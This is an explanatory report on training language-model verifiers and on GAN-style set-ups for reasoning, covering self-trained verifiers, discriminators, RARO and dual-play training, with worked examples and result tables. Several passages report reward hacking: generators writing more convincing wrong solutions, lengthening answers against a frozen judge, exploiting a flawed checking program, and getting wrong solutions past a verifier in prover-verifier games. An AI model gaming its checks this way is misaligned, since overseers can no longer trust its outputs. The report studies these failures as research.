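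Suppose the attempt is Solution C and the reference is Solution A. The teacher can compare them and produce the objection that one has four shares where the other has five. The student has to learn to produce the same objection from the problem alone. After training, the student works as a verifier without any reference solution.

The verifier is designed for a loop in which the generator writes a solution and the verifier returns a verdict with written feedback. If the verdict is "reject", the generator uses the feedback to revise its solution. The loop ends when the verifier accepts a solution or after a maximum number of rounds. Bad feedback does more harm here than when the verifier only chooses among finished solutions, because the generator acts on it.

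The training objective has two parts:

*L*<sub>STV</sub> = *L*<sub>OPD</sub> + λ*L*<sub>RL</sub>

Training makes this quantity as small as possible. The first part measures how far the student is from the teacher:

*L*<sub>OPD</sub> = the average of *D*(*V*<sub>student</sub>(*z* | *x*, *y*), *V*<sub>teacher</sub>(*z* | *x*, *y*, *s*))

*x* is a problem, *y* is the generator's attempt, *s* is the reference solution, and *z* is the verifier's whole response, including its verdict and feedback. Each *V* is a probability distribution over possible responses. *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The average is over the generator's attempts at the training problems.

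OPD stands for on-policy distillation. "Distillation" means training one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. "On-policy" means that the student generates the text used for training. Suppose the student has generated "The first error is in step". It might then give "2" a probability of 70%, while the teacher, given the same text and the reference, gives "1" a probability of 90%. Training moves the student's probabilities at this point toward the teacher's.

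The second part, *L*<sub>RL</sub>, is reinforcement learning that rewards the verifier when its verdict agrees with the answer key. The number λ sets how much this part counts. The two parts can conflict on Solution C, because the teacher may object to the four shares while the verifier is rewarded for accepting the solution. The method therefore still partly trains the verifier to accept right answers with bad reasoning.

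### What the training achieved

Wu and Raghunathan used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as both generator and verifier. They took two sets of problems from DAPO, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. The model solved problems in the "Hard" set in fewer than 20% of attempts and failed those in the "Hardest" set in all 32 attempts. Each set had about 150 test problems after they removed those that closely resembled training problems. They ran the loop 32 times on each problem, for up to 20 rounds, and after each round measured pass@1, the share of problems solved by a single attempt.

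By the final round, the generator had solved 20.6% of the Hard problems with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with the self-trained one, a gain of about a third. According to the paper's abstract, the method roughly doubles accuracy, but this can only describe the Hardest set, where the final figure was just 5.5%. With the self-trained verifier, the generator did better than a single attempt by Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger, which solved 17.8% of the Hard problems and 2.7% of the Hardest. However, the generator also had up to 20 chances to revise.

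They compared the method with three alternatives on the same generator:

- Training the verifier only on its verdicts helped slightly. These labels reward a correct rejection equally whether the verifier has found the flaw or guessed.
- Supervised copying, in which the student learns from feedback written by the teacher, gave no gain. Wu and Raghunathan think this is because the student never practises continuing its own text. Once it writes something the teacher wouldn't have written, it is in a situation it hasn't seen.
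- A meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults that a verifier reports really exist, had little effect as an extra source of reward. DeepSeek had trained one with human judgements of feedback, but Wu and Raghunathan didn't have access to it and used GPT-5.2 instead. Their result therefore says little about how well DeepSeek's own version works.

Better verdicts alone could have produced the improvement, so they tested the feedback separately by replacing the verdicts with the true ones and varying only the feedback. Feedback from the untrained model raised accuracy on the Hard problems by 5.2 percentage points, compared with only telling the generator that its solution appeared to be incorrect. Feedback from the trained verifier added another 3.2 points.

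Training also improved the verifier's verdicts. With the untrained verifier, scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat, so the generator was producing more convincing wrong solutions. This is a form of reward hacking that requires no change to the generator's weights. When the two verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those the trained one accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct.

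One of their examples concerns a sequence that starts with the numbers from 1 to 2020, after which every term is the average of the previous 2020 terms. The problem asks for the whole-number part of the limit. The generator answered 1010, from the simple average of the starting numbers, and the untrained verifier accepted this. The trained verifier rejected it and identified the false assumption that the limit is the simple average. (The correct answer is 1347, because later starting numbers enter into more of the averages and so count for more.)

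Its feedback isn't always this good. For a problem about a slow watch, the trained verifier rightly rejected a wrong answer, but its explanation was little use to a generator. It criticised the solution for finding an elapsed time of 140 hours, then gave the correct time as 140 hours.

The largest gains came in science. Wu and Raghunathan applied the same recipe to SciKnowEval, which covers chemistry, biology, physics and materials science.

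| Qwen3-8B on SciKnowEval | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Untrained verifier | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Self-trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |

Qwen3-235B, about 30 times the size of the generator, scored 8.0% and 23.6% without a verifier. The untrained verifier had the same limit of 20 rounds and barely helped, so more attempts alone don't explain the result. But the verifier was trained on science problems, so this is evidence that the training method also works for science, not that a verifier trained on mathematics would.

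A verifier can also be smaller than its generator. On the Hard mathematics problems, a trained 4-billion-parameter verifier brought the 8-billion-parameter generator to 26.4%, a point below the result with a trained 8-billion-parameter verifier. A trained 1.7-billion-parameter verifier reached 21.7%, about the same as an untrained 8-billion-parameter one. These results are encouraging for reducing the compute needed for verification, but all the models come from one family and none is large by current standards.

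Reference solutions also have a drawback. A problem often has several good solutions, and a teacher that compares an attempt with just one of them may object to a valid alternative. For this reason, Lightman and colleagues gave their annotators the final answers but not reference solutions. *VERPO* (2026) warns of a related problem, that a generator trained by a better-informed teacher can pick up the teacher's style or confidence without getting better at the task. If a verifier learned to sound as though it had seen the answer, it would be worse than one that hesitated.

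### Training a generator with the verifier's feedback

The trained verifier can also help improve the generator. Wu and Raghunathan call one way of doing this *verifier-in-the-loop training*. The generator revises its solution to each training problem over several rounds of feedback from the verifier, and gets a reward if the answer in its last solution matches the answer key. The verifier's weights stay frozen. Unlike the generator in a GAN, this one isn't rewarded for fooling the verifier.

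The generator had already stopped improving under ordinary RLVR. Training it with feedback raised its accuracy after the final round by 33% in relative terms, which is unsurprising given that it had practised with feedback. But its accuracy on first attempts, before it received any feedback, also rose, from 36.7% to 47.7% on the Hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the Hardest. The same amount of additional RLVR brought no gain.

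A further experiment suggests that most of this improvement in first attempts came from practising revision rather than from the verifier. The table shows pass@1 on the two sets combined.

| How the generator was trained | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR until it stopped improving | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Continuing from the first half of a reference solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| In the loop, with its own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
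| In the loop, with the self-trained verifier's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A generator that criticised its own work, without a trained verifier or reference solutions, achieved 6.1 of the 7.5 points of improvement on first attempts. Wu and Raghunathan also conclude that the loop itself produces most of the gain during training. The trained verifier helped more when it was also available after training, adding about four points after 20 rounds.

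They ran only one iteration of this procedure. They suggest that a better generator would produce harder mistakes for training the next verifier, which could then train an even better generator, but they haven't tested whether the gains continue.

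## How far does the GAN comparison hold for reasoning?

Wu and Raghunathan trained a verifier and then a generator, once each. Their procedure would be more like a GAN if they repeated the cycle, with each model learning from the other's latest version. But a GAN's discriminator is trained to distinguish real data from the generator's output, not correct answers from incorrect ones.

### What the best possible discriminator learns

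Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, define the game by a single quantity. Training the discriminator makes it larger, and training the generator makes it smaller. For reasoning, we can write it as

*V*(*D*, *G*) = (average of log *D*(*x*) over reference solutions) + (average of log(1 − *D*(*x*)) over generated solutions)

*G* is the generator, *D* is the discriminator, and *x* is a solution to some problem. *D*(*x*) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that *x* is a reference solution rather than a generated one. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A reference solution contributes about −0.1 to the first average if *D* scores it 0.9, but about −2.3 if *D* scores it 0.1.

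Let *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) be the probability that a solution drawn from the reference set is *x*, and *p*<sub>gen</sub>(*x*) the probability that the generator writes *x*. The part of *V* that depends on the score for *x* is then

*p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) log *D*(*x*) + *p*<sub>gen</sub>(*x*) log(1 − *D*(*x*))

This is largest when its derivative with respect to *D*(*x*) is zero, which gives the best possible discriminator:

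*D*(*x*) = *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) / (*p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) + *p*<sub>gen</sub>(*x*))

In this formula, *D*(*x*) is the share of the copies of *x* that would come from the reference set if we mixed equal numbers of reference and generated solutions. The formula doesn't depend on whether *x* is correct.

The discriminator can mark correct work as fake when the generator uses a valid method more often than experts do. For example, the problem of Jeff and Brad can be solved by false position, an old and unusual but valid method. It starts with a guess that Brad gets 10 dollars. Jeff then gets 40, and the total is 50. The real total is twice that, so Jeff gets 80. Suppose that experts use this method 1% of the time and the generator uses it 30% of the time. Among 1,000 expert solutions and 1,000 generated ones, about 10 expert solutions and 300 generated ones will use it, so *D* is 10/310, or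 about 0.03.

The table adds made-up frequencies for the three solutions from the start of this report.

| Solution | Correct? | Share of reference solutions | Share of generated solutions | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting shares (Solution A) | yes | 90% | 45% | 0.67 |
| False position | yes | 1% | 30% | 0.03 |
| Wrong division (Solution B) | no | 4% | 20% | 0.17 |
| Two errors that cancel (Solution C) | no | 5% | 5% | 0.50 |

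Solution C gets 0.5 because its mistake is equally common in both sets, and false position scores lower than either wrong solution. If these scores were used as rewards, the generator's average reward would be about 0.37, so GRPO would train it to write Solution C more often and to stop using false position.

A pure discriminator therefore measures resemblance to the reference set. Resemblance can be a rough substitute for correctness when the reference set is nearly all correct and the generator makes many mistakes, which is why Solution B scores well below Solution A. It becomes a worse substitute as the generator improves, because a smaller share of the differences between the generator's work and the experts' are mistakes.

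Real discriminators also can't count copies of each solution, since long solutions almost never repeat word for word, so they have to rely on features that differ between the two sets. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) warn that a discriminator that reads raw text may rely on wordiness, word choice or formatting. To test whether a discriminator's score can stand in for correctness, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to fix bugs in Python programs, with the score as the only reward and fixes by human programmers as the reference set. The model learned to make small edits, as people do, but its accuracy didn't improve. They point out that if the discriminator had learned to recognise correct fixes, its score would have worked as a verifier and accuracy would have gone up.

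Multiplying the discriminator's score by a correctness check, which is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, gave much better results. A wrong fix then scores 0, however human it looks. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with training on the tests alone, and the edits stayed small. The model trained on the tests alone tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to.

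Rewarding resemblance to expert solutions can also protect against reward hacking. In a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed checking program, training on the program's verdicts alone taught the model to exploit the flaw. Adding the discriminator raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the model rarely exploited the flaw. This can work because, under the formula, a trick that the generator uses often and experts never use has a *D* close to zero. But so does a valid new method, such as false position. Multiplying by a correctness check ensures that such a method earns more than a wrong answer, but still very little.

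### What is left when training ends

When the discriminator is the best possible one, the quantity *V* becomes

*V* = −log 4 + 2 × JSD(*p*<sub>ref</sub>, *p*<sub>gen</sub>)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from Wu and Raghunathan's training objective. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the generator does best by reproducing the reference distribution exactly, including its mistakes. In the example, it would write Solution B 4% of the time and Solution C 5%. *p*<sub>ref</sub> and *p*<sub>gen</sub> are then equal for every solution, and *D* is 0.5 everywhere.

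An ideal GAN therefore ends with a discriminator that does no better than chance. That is harmless in image generation but a serious problem for a proposal whose main product is the verifier. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) says its own critic would also be reduced to guessing against an optimal generator.

Real training rarely gets this far. The proof assumes models of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every stage. A discriminator saved partway through training would have learned something, but mainly how one generator differed from the reference set at that moment. Another generator would differ in other ways, so what the discriminator learned isn't much use in a standalone verifier.

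Research on learning by imitation offers a way to keep something more durable. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) builds the generator's own probabilities into the discriminator. Applied to whole solutions, its formula is

*D*(*x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)) / (exp(*f*(*x*)) + *p*<sub>gen</sub>(*x*))

Only *f* has to be learned, since a language model's probabilities are available during training. Comparing this discriminator with the best possible one shows that exp(*f*(*x*)) must equal *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*). So *f* remains informative even after *D* outputs 0.5 for every solution, and it can serve as a reward for another generator. However, *f* only measures how common a solution is among experts, so the faulty Solution C gets a higher score (log 0.05, or about −3.0) than false position (log 0.01, or about −4.6).

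### If the target is correctness

Now suppose the labels record whether each solution is correct instead of where it came from. The best possible score for *x* is then the probability that *x* is correct, which is 1 or 0 for a complete solution to a mathematics problem. The score no longer depends on *p*<sub>ref</sub> or *p*<sub>gen</sub>, so false position scores 1 and Solution C scores 0, however often anyone writes them.

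The end of training also differs from that of a GAN. If the generator becomes perfect, the verifier should accept everything the generator writes, but its scores can remain informative because it can still reject wrong solutions from other sources. The verifier does run short of new mistakes to learn from, because a very good generator makes few.

The generator and verifier are also only partly in competition, whereas in a GAN whatever helps one network hurts the other. When the generator writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it, both have done well. Their rewards conflict only over wrong solutions, and only if the generator is rewarded when the verifier accepts one.

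The drawback is that correctness labels often take a lot of work to produce, whereas a GAN automatically labels each sample by its origin. Avoiding that work is much of the appeal of a GAN for reasoning, but origin labels can only teach a model to recognize where a solution came from, not whether it is correct.

### Why text needs reinforcement learning

An image GAN can be trained through small corrections because a pixel's brightness is a number that can change slightly, for example from 0.50 to 0.51. The gradient, which measures how such a change would affect the discriminator's score, passes back through the discriminator into the generator's weights.

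Text can't be adjusted by small amounts like this, because a language model picks each token from a fixed list. Even if the discriminator could indicate a slight change to a token such as "25", there would probably be no token that matched the result. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives this as the main reason why GANs had made little progress on text.

Researchers training GANs on text used reinforcement learning with the discriminator's score as the reward, which requires only the score of a finished text, not its gradient. This gives the generator much less information, because one number covers the whole sequence. To estimate a reward for each token, SeqGAN has the generator complete each unfinished sequence several times and averages the discriminator's scores. Developers of step verifiers use nearly the same method when they label a step by sampling endings, but they compare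 the endings with an answer key.

In an image GAN, the judge must be a network that gradients can pass through. Reinforcement learning doesn't need those gradients, so it can use scores from any source, including a program that runs tests or a generative verifier. This makes it easy to train the generator with a verifier in place of the discriminator, although making a good verifier is still difficult.

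### What text GANs achieved

SeqGAN's results were promising. Yu and colleagues trained small networks on 16,394 Chinese four-line poems, then asked 70 experts whether a person or a machine had written each of 60 poems. The experts attributed 54% of SeqGAN's poems to people, compared with 42% for a network trained only to predict the next token and 60% for real poems. On artificial sequences, with another network as the standard for realism, SeqGAN scored 8.74 against 9.04 for ordinary training (lower is better).

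Other text GANs followed, and most reported similar gains in quality. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) showed that these comparisons had left out diversity. A model can get an excellent score for quality by writing one good sentence over and over.

Caccia and colleagues used a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a language model favours its most likely tokens. Lowering it makes text safer and more repetitive, with no further training. At a temperature of 0.4, an ordinary model scored 5.50 on the artificial task, far better than SeqGAN's 8.74. At 0.001 it scored 4.58, while repeating a single sequence. To compare the models fairly, they varied the temperature and plotted quality against diversity. The ordinary models did better than the GANs at every level of diversity, even though the GANs had six times as many trial runs to find good settings.

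Their experiments also suggest where the apparent gains came from. The generator's output became much less varied as soon as adversarial training began, much as it does when the sampling temperature is lowered. Adversarial training worked best when it followed a lot of ordinary training and changed the model very little. None of these tests measured whether a text was true or an argument valid.

### What has changed since

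The networks of 2016 had to learn to write and to judge almost from scratch. Today the generator and discriminator can both start as capable language models, and the reinforcement learning needed to train them is routine. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used these advantages to train small open models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, a proprietary OpenAI model. They could see its text but not its internal probabilities. The discriminator began as a copy of the generator and learned to score GPT-5-Chat's answer above the generator's answer to the same prompt. The generator learned through GRPO, with the discriminator's score as its reward.

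Adversarial training raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 50.0 to 52.1 on 500 held-out prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, the usual method, reached 50.6, and the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7. These are small differences on a test of general chat, and the student's lead over its teacher probably reflects the judge more than the student's ability. Still, human evaluators also preferred the adversarially trained models in most comparisons. A text GAN had beaten ordinary training, which Caccia and colleagues had not seen with any of the text GANs they tested.

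Chi and colleagues found that adversarial training worked better when they first trained both models on the teacher's answers. With a 7-billion-parameter model, skipping this step for the discriminator lowered the final score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below plain fine-tuning. Skipping it for the generator lowered the score to 49.7, which they think happened because the discriminator could too easily tell the generator's answers from the teacher's.

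Chi and colleagues' most relevant result for verifiers comes from freezing the discriminator. The generator then began to reward hack after about 300 training steps, and its answers grew to as many as 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept learning, they saw no such drift over thousands of steps. This is good evidence that a judge resists reward hacking for longer if it trains on the generator's latest output. But they also considered response length when choosing which saved version of each model to report, so length may have remained a concern.

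The loss of diversity hasn't gone away either. In a toy experiment by Chi and colleagues, the adversarially trained student concentrated on the part of the teacher's distribution that it could match well, while ordinary imitation tried to cover all of it. This is a disadvantage for training a verifier, which needs many different solutions to learn from, although Chi and colleagues count it as an advantage, and it may be one for a chatbot that gives one answer per question. Whether adversarial training reduces diversity also depends on what it is compared with. Damani and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with a discriminator produced more varied stories than reinforcement learning without one, since a discriminator penalises anything that the generator does much more often than people do.

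### Three set-ups that resemble a GAN

Researchers now compare several kinds of paired training to GANs, and not all of them produce a verifier.

| Set-up | What the generator or solver faces | What its opponent earns rewards for | What is left for checking solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator against generator | A judge of where solutions come from | Telling reference solutions from generated ones | A measure of resemblance |
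| Verifier against deceiver | A judge of correctness | Correct verdicts | A verifier |
| Problem-setter against solver | New problems | Problems that the solver often fails | Nothing |

The top row includes the systems from Chi and colleagues and from Damani and colleagues, although the Damani system adds a correctness check. It also includes the critic from Cai and colleagues and *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, which also rewards its discriminator when its judgment matches whether the final answer is correct. Prover-verifier games, in which a generator earns rewards for getting wrong solutions past a verifier, belong in the middle row. They are the closest to the proposal for a standalone verifier, because the labels record whether a solution is correct and the generator searches for the verifier's soundness errors.

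PasoDoble is an example of the bottom row. Its creators' own summary calls it "GAN-style" and asks whether two language models can train against each other as GANs do. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, start with two copies of the same model. The Proposer reads a passage of mathematical text and writes a question with an answer. The Solver attempts the question several times and earns a reward of 1 whenever its answer matches the Proposer's. If *p* is the share of attempts that match, the Proposer's reward is

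1.1 − *p* + 0.2 × (a score for how different the question is from recent ones)

The reward is therefore higher for harder questions. Its first part is about 0.77 if two of six attempts match and 0.1 if all six match.

The Proposer could make a question "hard" by attaching a wrong answer to it, so it earns nothing unless *p* is above 0.2. It also earns nothing for questions too similar to recent ones. The Solver trains only on questions above the threshold that it doesn't always get right. Zhang, Huang and colleagues compared the Proposer's answers with GPT-5 mini's and found that the two agreed on 31% of the questions below the threshold and 73% of those the Solver trained on. So if GPT-5 mini was right, about a quarter of the training questions had a wrong answer, and the Solver was rewarded for reproducing it. The filter also discards questions that are sound but very hard. The method relies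 on agreement between two copies of one model and uses no learned verifier.

The headline result is a rise from 35.3% to 51.2% in average accuracy on six mathematics tests for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Only part of this came from the contest between the two models:

| Stage of training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, with four worked examples in the prompt | 35.3% |
| After fine-tuning on the required format | 41.5% |
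| After training on questions from a frozen Proposer | 46.8% |
| After training both models together | 51.2% |

Training the Proposer alongside the Solver added 4.4 of the 16 points. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, improved only from 11.7% to 12.1%.

Normal training raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 24.6% after the initial fine-tuning to 38.3%. In a control experiment, the Solver instead received random rewards for answers in the right format and nothing for the rest, and the score still reached 32.2%. More than half of the gain therefore didn't depend on whether the Solver's answers were right. Zhang, Huang and colleagues emphasise the other six points, which came from learning from the Proposer's answers.

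A problem-setter could still help train a verifier by supplying problems of suitable difficulty as the generator and verifier improve. A verifier's acceptances are unreliable when almost every attempt is wrong, and PasoDoble's reward pushes the Proposer toward questions that the Solver sometimes gets right. But the correct answers would have to come from a more reliable source than the problem-setter.

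## Can a verifier learn by telling expert reasoning from generated reasoning?

A discriminator trained only to tell expert solutions from generated ones ends up measuring how closely a solution resembles the expert ones. Researchers keep trying the approach because many fields have plenty of expert solutions but no answer key. Cai and colleagues mention highly upvoted answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, as one source. If a model could learn to judge reasoning from such examples, nobody would have to label the reasoning.

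The two systems closest to a GAN deal with the discriminator's weakness in different ways. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, which Qihao Liu and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University published in December 2025, keeps the GAN objective and adds an answer key. Cai and colleagues' RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization) uses only expert answers, but shows its discriminator an expert answer and a generated one side by side. Both made generators better at mathematics, but there is much less evidence that either produced a good verifier.

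### Judging reasoning slice by slice

In the main experiment by Liu and colleagues, the generator is a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The discriminator is a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family.

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, and language models judge such long texts unreliably. A program cuts the reasoning at natural breaks, such as new lines and words like "Wait" or "Therefore". It then merges neighbouring pieces into slices, ending each slice when a new line of thought begins or the slice reaches 320 tokens. The discriminator writes a brief analysis of each slice and marks it "yes" if the reasoning is sound and "no" if not.

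The generator's reward is the sum of two numbers:

*R*<sub>generator</sub> = *R*<sub>match</sub> + *R*<sub>slices</sub>

*R*<sub>match</sub> is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. *R*<sub>slices</sub> is the share of slices marked "yes". *R*<sub>slices</sub> gives GRPO a training signal even when every solution in a group has a wrong answer.

The discriminator's reward also has two parts:

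*R*<sub>discriminator</sub> = *R*<sub>GAN</sub> + 0.5 × *R*<sub>agree</sub>

*R*<sub>GAN</sub> is the quantity *V* from the original GAN, with the two averages taken over slices instead of whole solutions. *R*<sub>agree</sub> is the share of slices whose mark agrees with the final answer, so a "yes" counts when the answer is right and a "no" counts when the answer is wrong. Liu and colleagues argue that right answers are more likely to rest on sound reasoning. On Solution C, *R*<sub>agree</sub> penalizes the discriminator for marking slices with false steps "no".

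Suppose the generator writes a four-slice solution and gets the right answer. The discriminator gives the slices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6 of coming from a reference solution. If we assume that anything above 0.5 counts as a "yes", three of the four slices get a "yes", so the generator's reward is 1 + 0.75 = 1.75. Suppose also that four reference slices get 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. Then *R*<sub>GAN</sub> is −0.23 − 0.99 = −1.22, *R*<sub>agree</sub> is 0.75, and the discriminator's reward is about −0.84. The table compares this with two other ways of scoring the same solution.

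| Probabilities for the four generated slices | Generator's reward | *R*<sub>GAN</sub> | *R*<sub>agree</sub> | Discriminator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.2, 0.6 | 1.75 | −1.22 | 0.75 | −0.84 |
| 0.8 for all four (accepts everything) | 2 | −1.84 | 1 | −1.34 |
| 0.2 for all four (rejects everything) | 1 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.45 |

The discriminator gets more reward for recognizing generated text than for agreeing with the answer key, so it does best by rejecting every slice of a generated solution, even when the answer is right. When the answer is wrong, both parts of the reward favour rejection. The answer key determines the verdict only if the discriminator can't tell generated slices from reference slices. *R*<sub>GAN</sub> then favours a score of 0.5 for every slice, and a small incentive from *R*<sub>agree</sub> is enough to move the score above or below that.

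The discriminator, a small model, also learns to judge correctness from a stronger model's labels before joint training starts. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini judge slices of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on a tenth of the training problems, and fine-tuned the discriminator on equal numbers of "yes" and "no" judgments.

### Where the improvement came from

Liu and colleagues tested the generator on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, and added the parts of the method one at a time. Each score is an average over 30 runs.

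| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.0% | 38.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers | 56.3% | 40.7% |
| With a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter judge, not fine-tuned | 56.7% | 40.4% |
| With the frozen discriminator, fine-tuned on o4-mini's judgments | 58.6% | 42.0% |
| Discriminator keeps learning, from *R*<sub>agree</sub> only | 59.4% | 42.8% |
| Discriminator keeps learning, from *R*<sub>GAN</sub> only | 60.2% | 43.3% |
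| Discriminator keeps learning, from both | 61.3% | 44.3% |

Of the 7.3 points gained on AIME 2024, ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 2.3, the frozen discriminator for 2.3 and joint training for 2.7. Joint training provides a little over a third of the total gain, and about half of the gain over ordinary reinforcement learning. AIME 2024 had 30 problems, so 2.7 points is less than one extra problem per attempt. Joint training also added 2.3 points on AIME 2025, so its gain is less likely to be due to chance.

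*R*<sub>GAN</sub> helped more than *R*<sub>agree</sub> even though it doesn't depend on correctness, which the choice of reference solutions may explain. The reference slices presumably came from the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning included in the training set. The generator already wrote in a style similar to DeepSeek-R1's but was much weaker, so an unusually large share of the differences between their reasoning may have been differences in quality. A generator as good as its references would gain less from imitating them.

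Slice length mattered about as much as joint training did. Accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed between 61.0% and 61.5% for slices of 320 to 800 tokens, but fell to 57.4% at 160 tokens and 56.5% at 1,120. Liu and colleagues think that very short slices often contain no error to learn from, while very long ones nearly always contain one, so almost every label is "no". Limiting the discriminator to 128 tokens per slice cut training time from 43 hours to 19 without reducing accuracy. Ordinary reinforcement learning took 16 hours.

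Another experiment removed the reward for final answers. The generator stopped after three slices, and the discriminator's marks were its only reward. After 6 hours of training, the generator reached 57.7% on AIME 2024, slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning did in 16 hours. There was no final answer for the marks to agree with, so the discriminator presumably learned from *R*<sub>GAN</sub> alone.

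Liu and colleagues suggest that the method could therefore extend to mathematical proofs, where checking final answers doesn't help. They don't test this, and the discriminator may still have relied on what it had learned from o4-mini. When Damani and colleagues used a discriminator's score as the only reward for fixing programs, accuracy didn't improve.

### Was the discriminator any good at finding errors?

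Liu and colleagues say that joint training makes the discriminator more accurate, but they report no independent test of its error detection. After training, they use only the generator. A fairly simple test would be to count the discriminator's soundness and completeness errors before and after joint training, using solutions with known faults from several other generators.

The paper does include sample verdicts, and one shows why accuracy would be worth measuring. The problem is to find the 2015th "wise number", meaning a number that is the difference between the squares of two positive integers. The generator concludes that it is 2687, which is the 2015th positive integer that is odd or a multiple of 4. The wise numbers are all of these integers except 1 and 4, so the correct answer is 2689. The discriminator rightly marks the slice "no" because the generator hasn't checked the count,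 but its explanation wrongly gives 1 as an example of a wise number, and counting 1 as wise is half of the mistake that leads to 2687.

Better results from the generator are indirect evidence that the marks carry some information about quality, but they don't show how much, because a generator can also improve by imitating a stronger model's habits. Liu and colleagues show that their method can transmit habits very effectively. They trained a discriminator to tell reasoning by Google's Gemini from reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, then trained the generator against it for 3,000 steps. The generator never saw Gemini's reasoning. Ten undergraduate and doctoral students compared 200 slices of the generator's reasoning with slices of Gemini's. They could tell which was which 82.3% of the time before the training and 55.9% afterwards, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

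The imitation succeeded, but the discriminator guided the generator toward a style without needing to judge whether the reasoning was right. Training a discriminator this way may therefore not produce a useful verifier.

### Comparing an answer with an expert's

Cai and colleagues start from a difficulty with ordinary fine-tuning. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, and many chains can lead to the same answer. To train the model directly to give the expert's answer, we would have to add up the probabilities of all those chains, which is impractical.

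They take an indirect route through *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from examples of expert behaviour. If a generator trains on a reward *r* with a limit on how far it can drift from its original self, the best it can do has a known form:

*p*(*a* | *q*) = *p*<sub>0</sub>(*a* | *q*) × exp(*r*(*a*, *q*)/β) / *Z*(*q*)

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the original generator's probability of giving answer *a* to question *q*, β sets how strict the limit is, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The task is to find the reward that makes expert answers most probable. Cai and colleagues show that the way to improve a reward is to raise it for expert answers and lower it for the generator's current answers, which is again what a discriminator does.

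RARO shows its judge, called a critic, an expert's answer and the generator's answer to the same question, in either order. The critic decides which one the expert wrote or declares a tie. If it judged one answer at a time instead, it could only guess once the generator matched the experts, and its random verdicts would be useless as rewards. On the mathematical tasks, the rewards are as follows.

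| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Generator's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer is the expert's | 1 | 0 |
| The generated answer is the expert's | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

If the two answers are identical, the critic's average reward is 0.5 for guessing and 0.55 for declaring a tie. It should declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure of its guess. The generator then gets a reliable 0.6 for matching the expert, instead of 0 or 1 with equal probability.

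Under these rules, the critic is much closer to a verifier than a GAN's discriminator is. If a problem has one right answer and the expert gives it, any different generated answer must be wrong, so the critic can identify the expert's answer by judging which one is correct. If both answers are correct, they are the same, and the critic should declare a tie. The critic could still use formatting as a shortcut, but judging correctness also works. Poems have no single right answer, so the critic can only learn what expert poems are like.

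This also means that when RARO trains on mathematics, it uses more or less the same information as an answer key. Its DeepMath dataset has about 103,000 problems with known answers and example reasoning, but Cai and colleagues discarded the reasoning, so each expert demonstration is just a final answer. RARO still needs these answers, though it doesn't need a program that can tell whether two answers are equivalent.

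The critic receives only the generator's answer, not the chain of thought behind it, so it doesn't compare expert reasoning with generated reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, from a number puzzle called Countdown, the generator had to make 24 from 19, 11, 48 and 6. On its twentieth attempt it found 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)), which is correct. Along the way it had dismissed 36 and 50 as "too low", though both are above 24. Neither mistake would count against the generator, because the critic doesn't receive the chain of thought.

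### What keeps RARO stable

Cai and colleagues removed the main parts of RARO one at a time and retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on DeepMath. The untrained model scored 29.6%.

| Version | Accuracy | Problem during training |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% | |
| Separate models for generator and critic | 39.4% | |
| No ties | 38.6% | |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% | The generator's rewards vary much more |
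| Critic doesn't write out its reasoning | 35.9% | The critic always declares a tie |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% | Rewards swing widely, then the critic always declares a tie |

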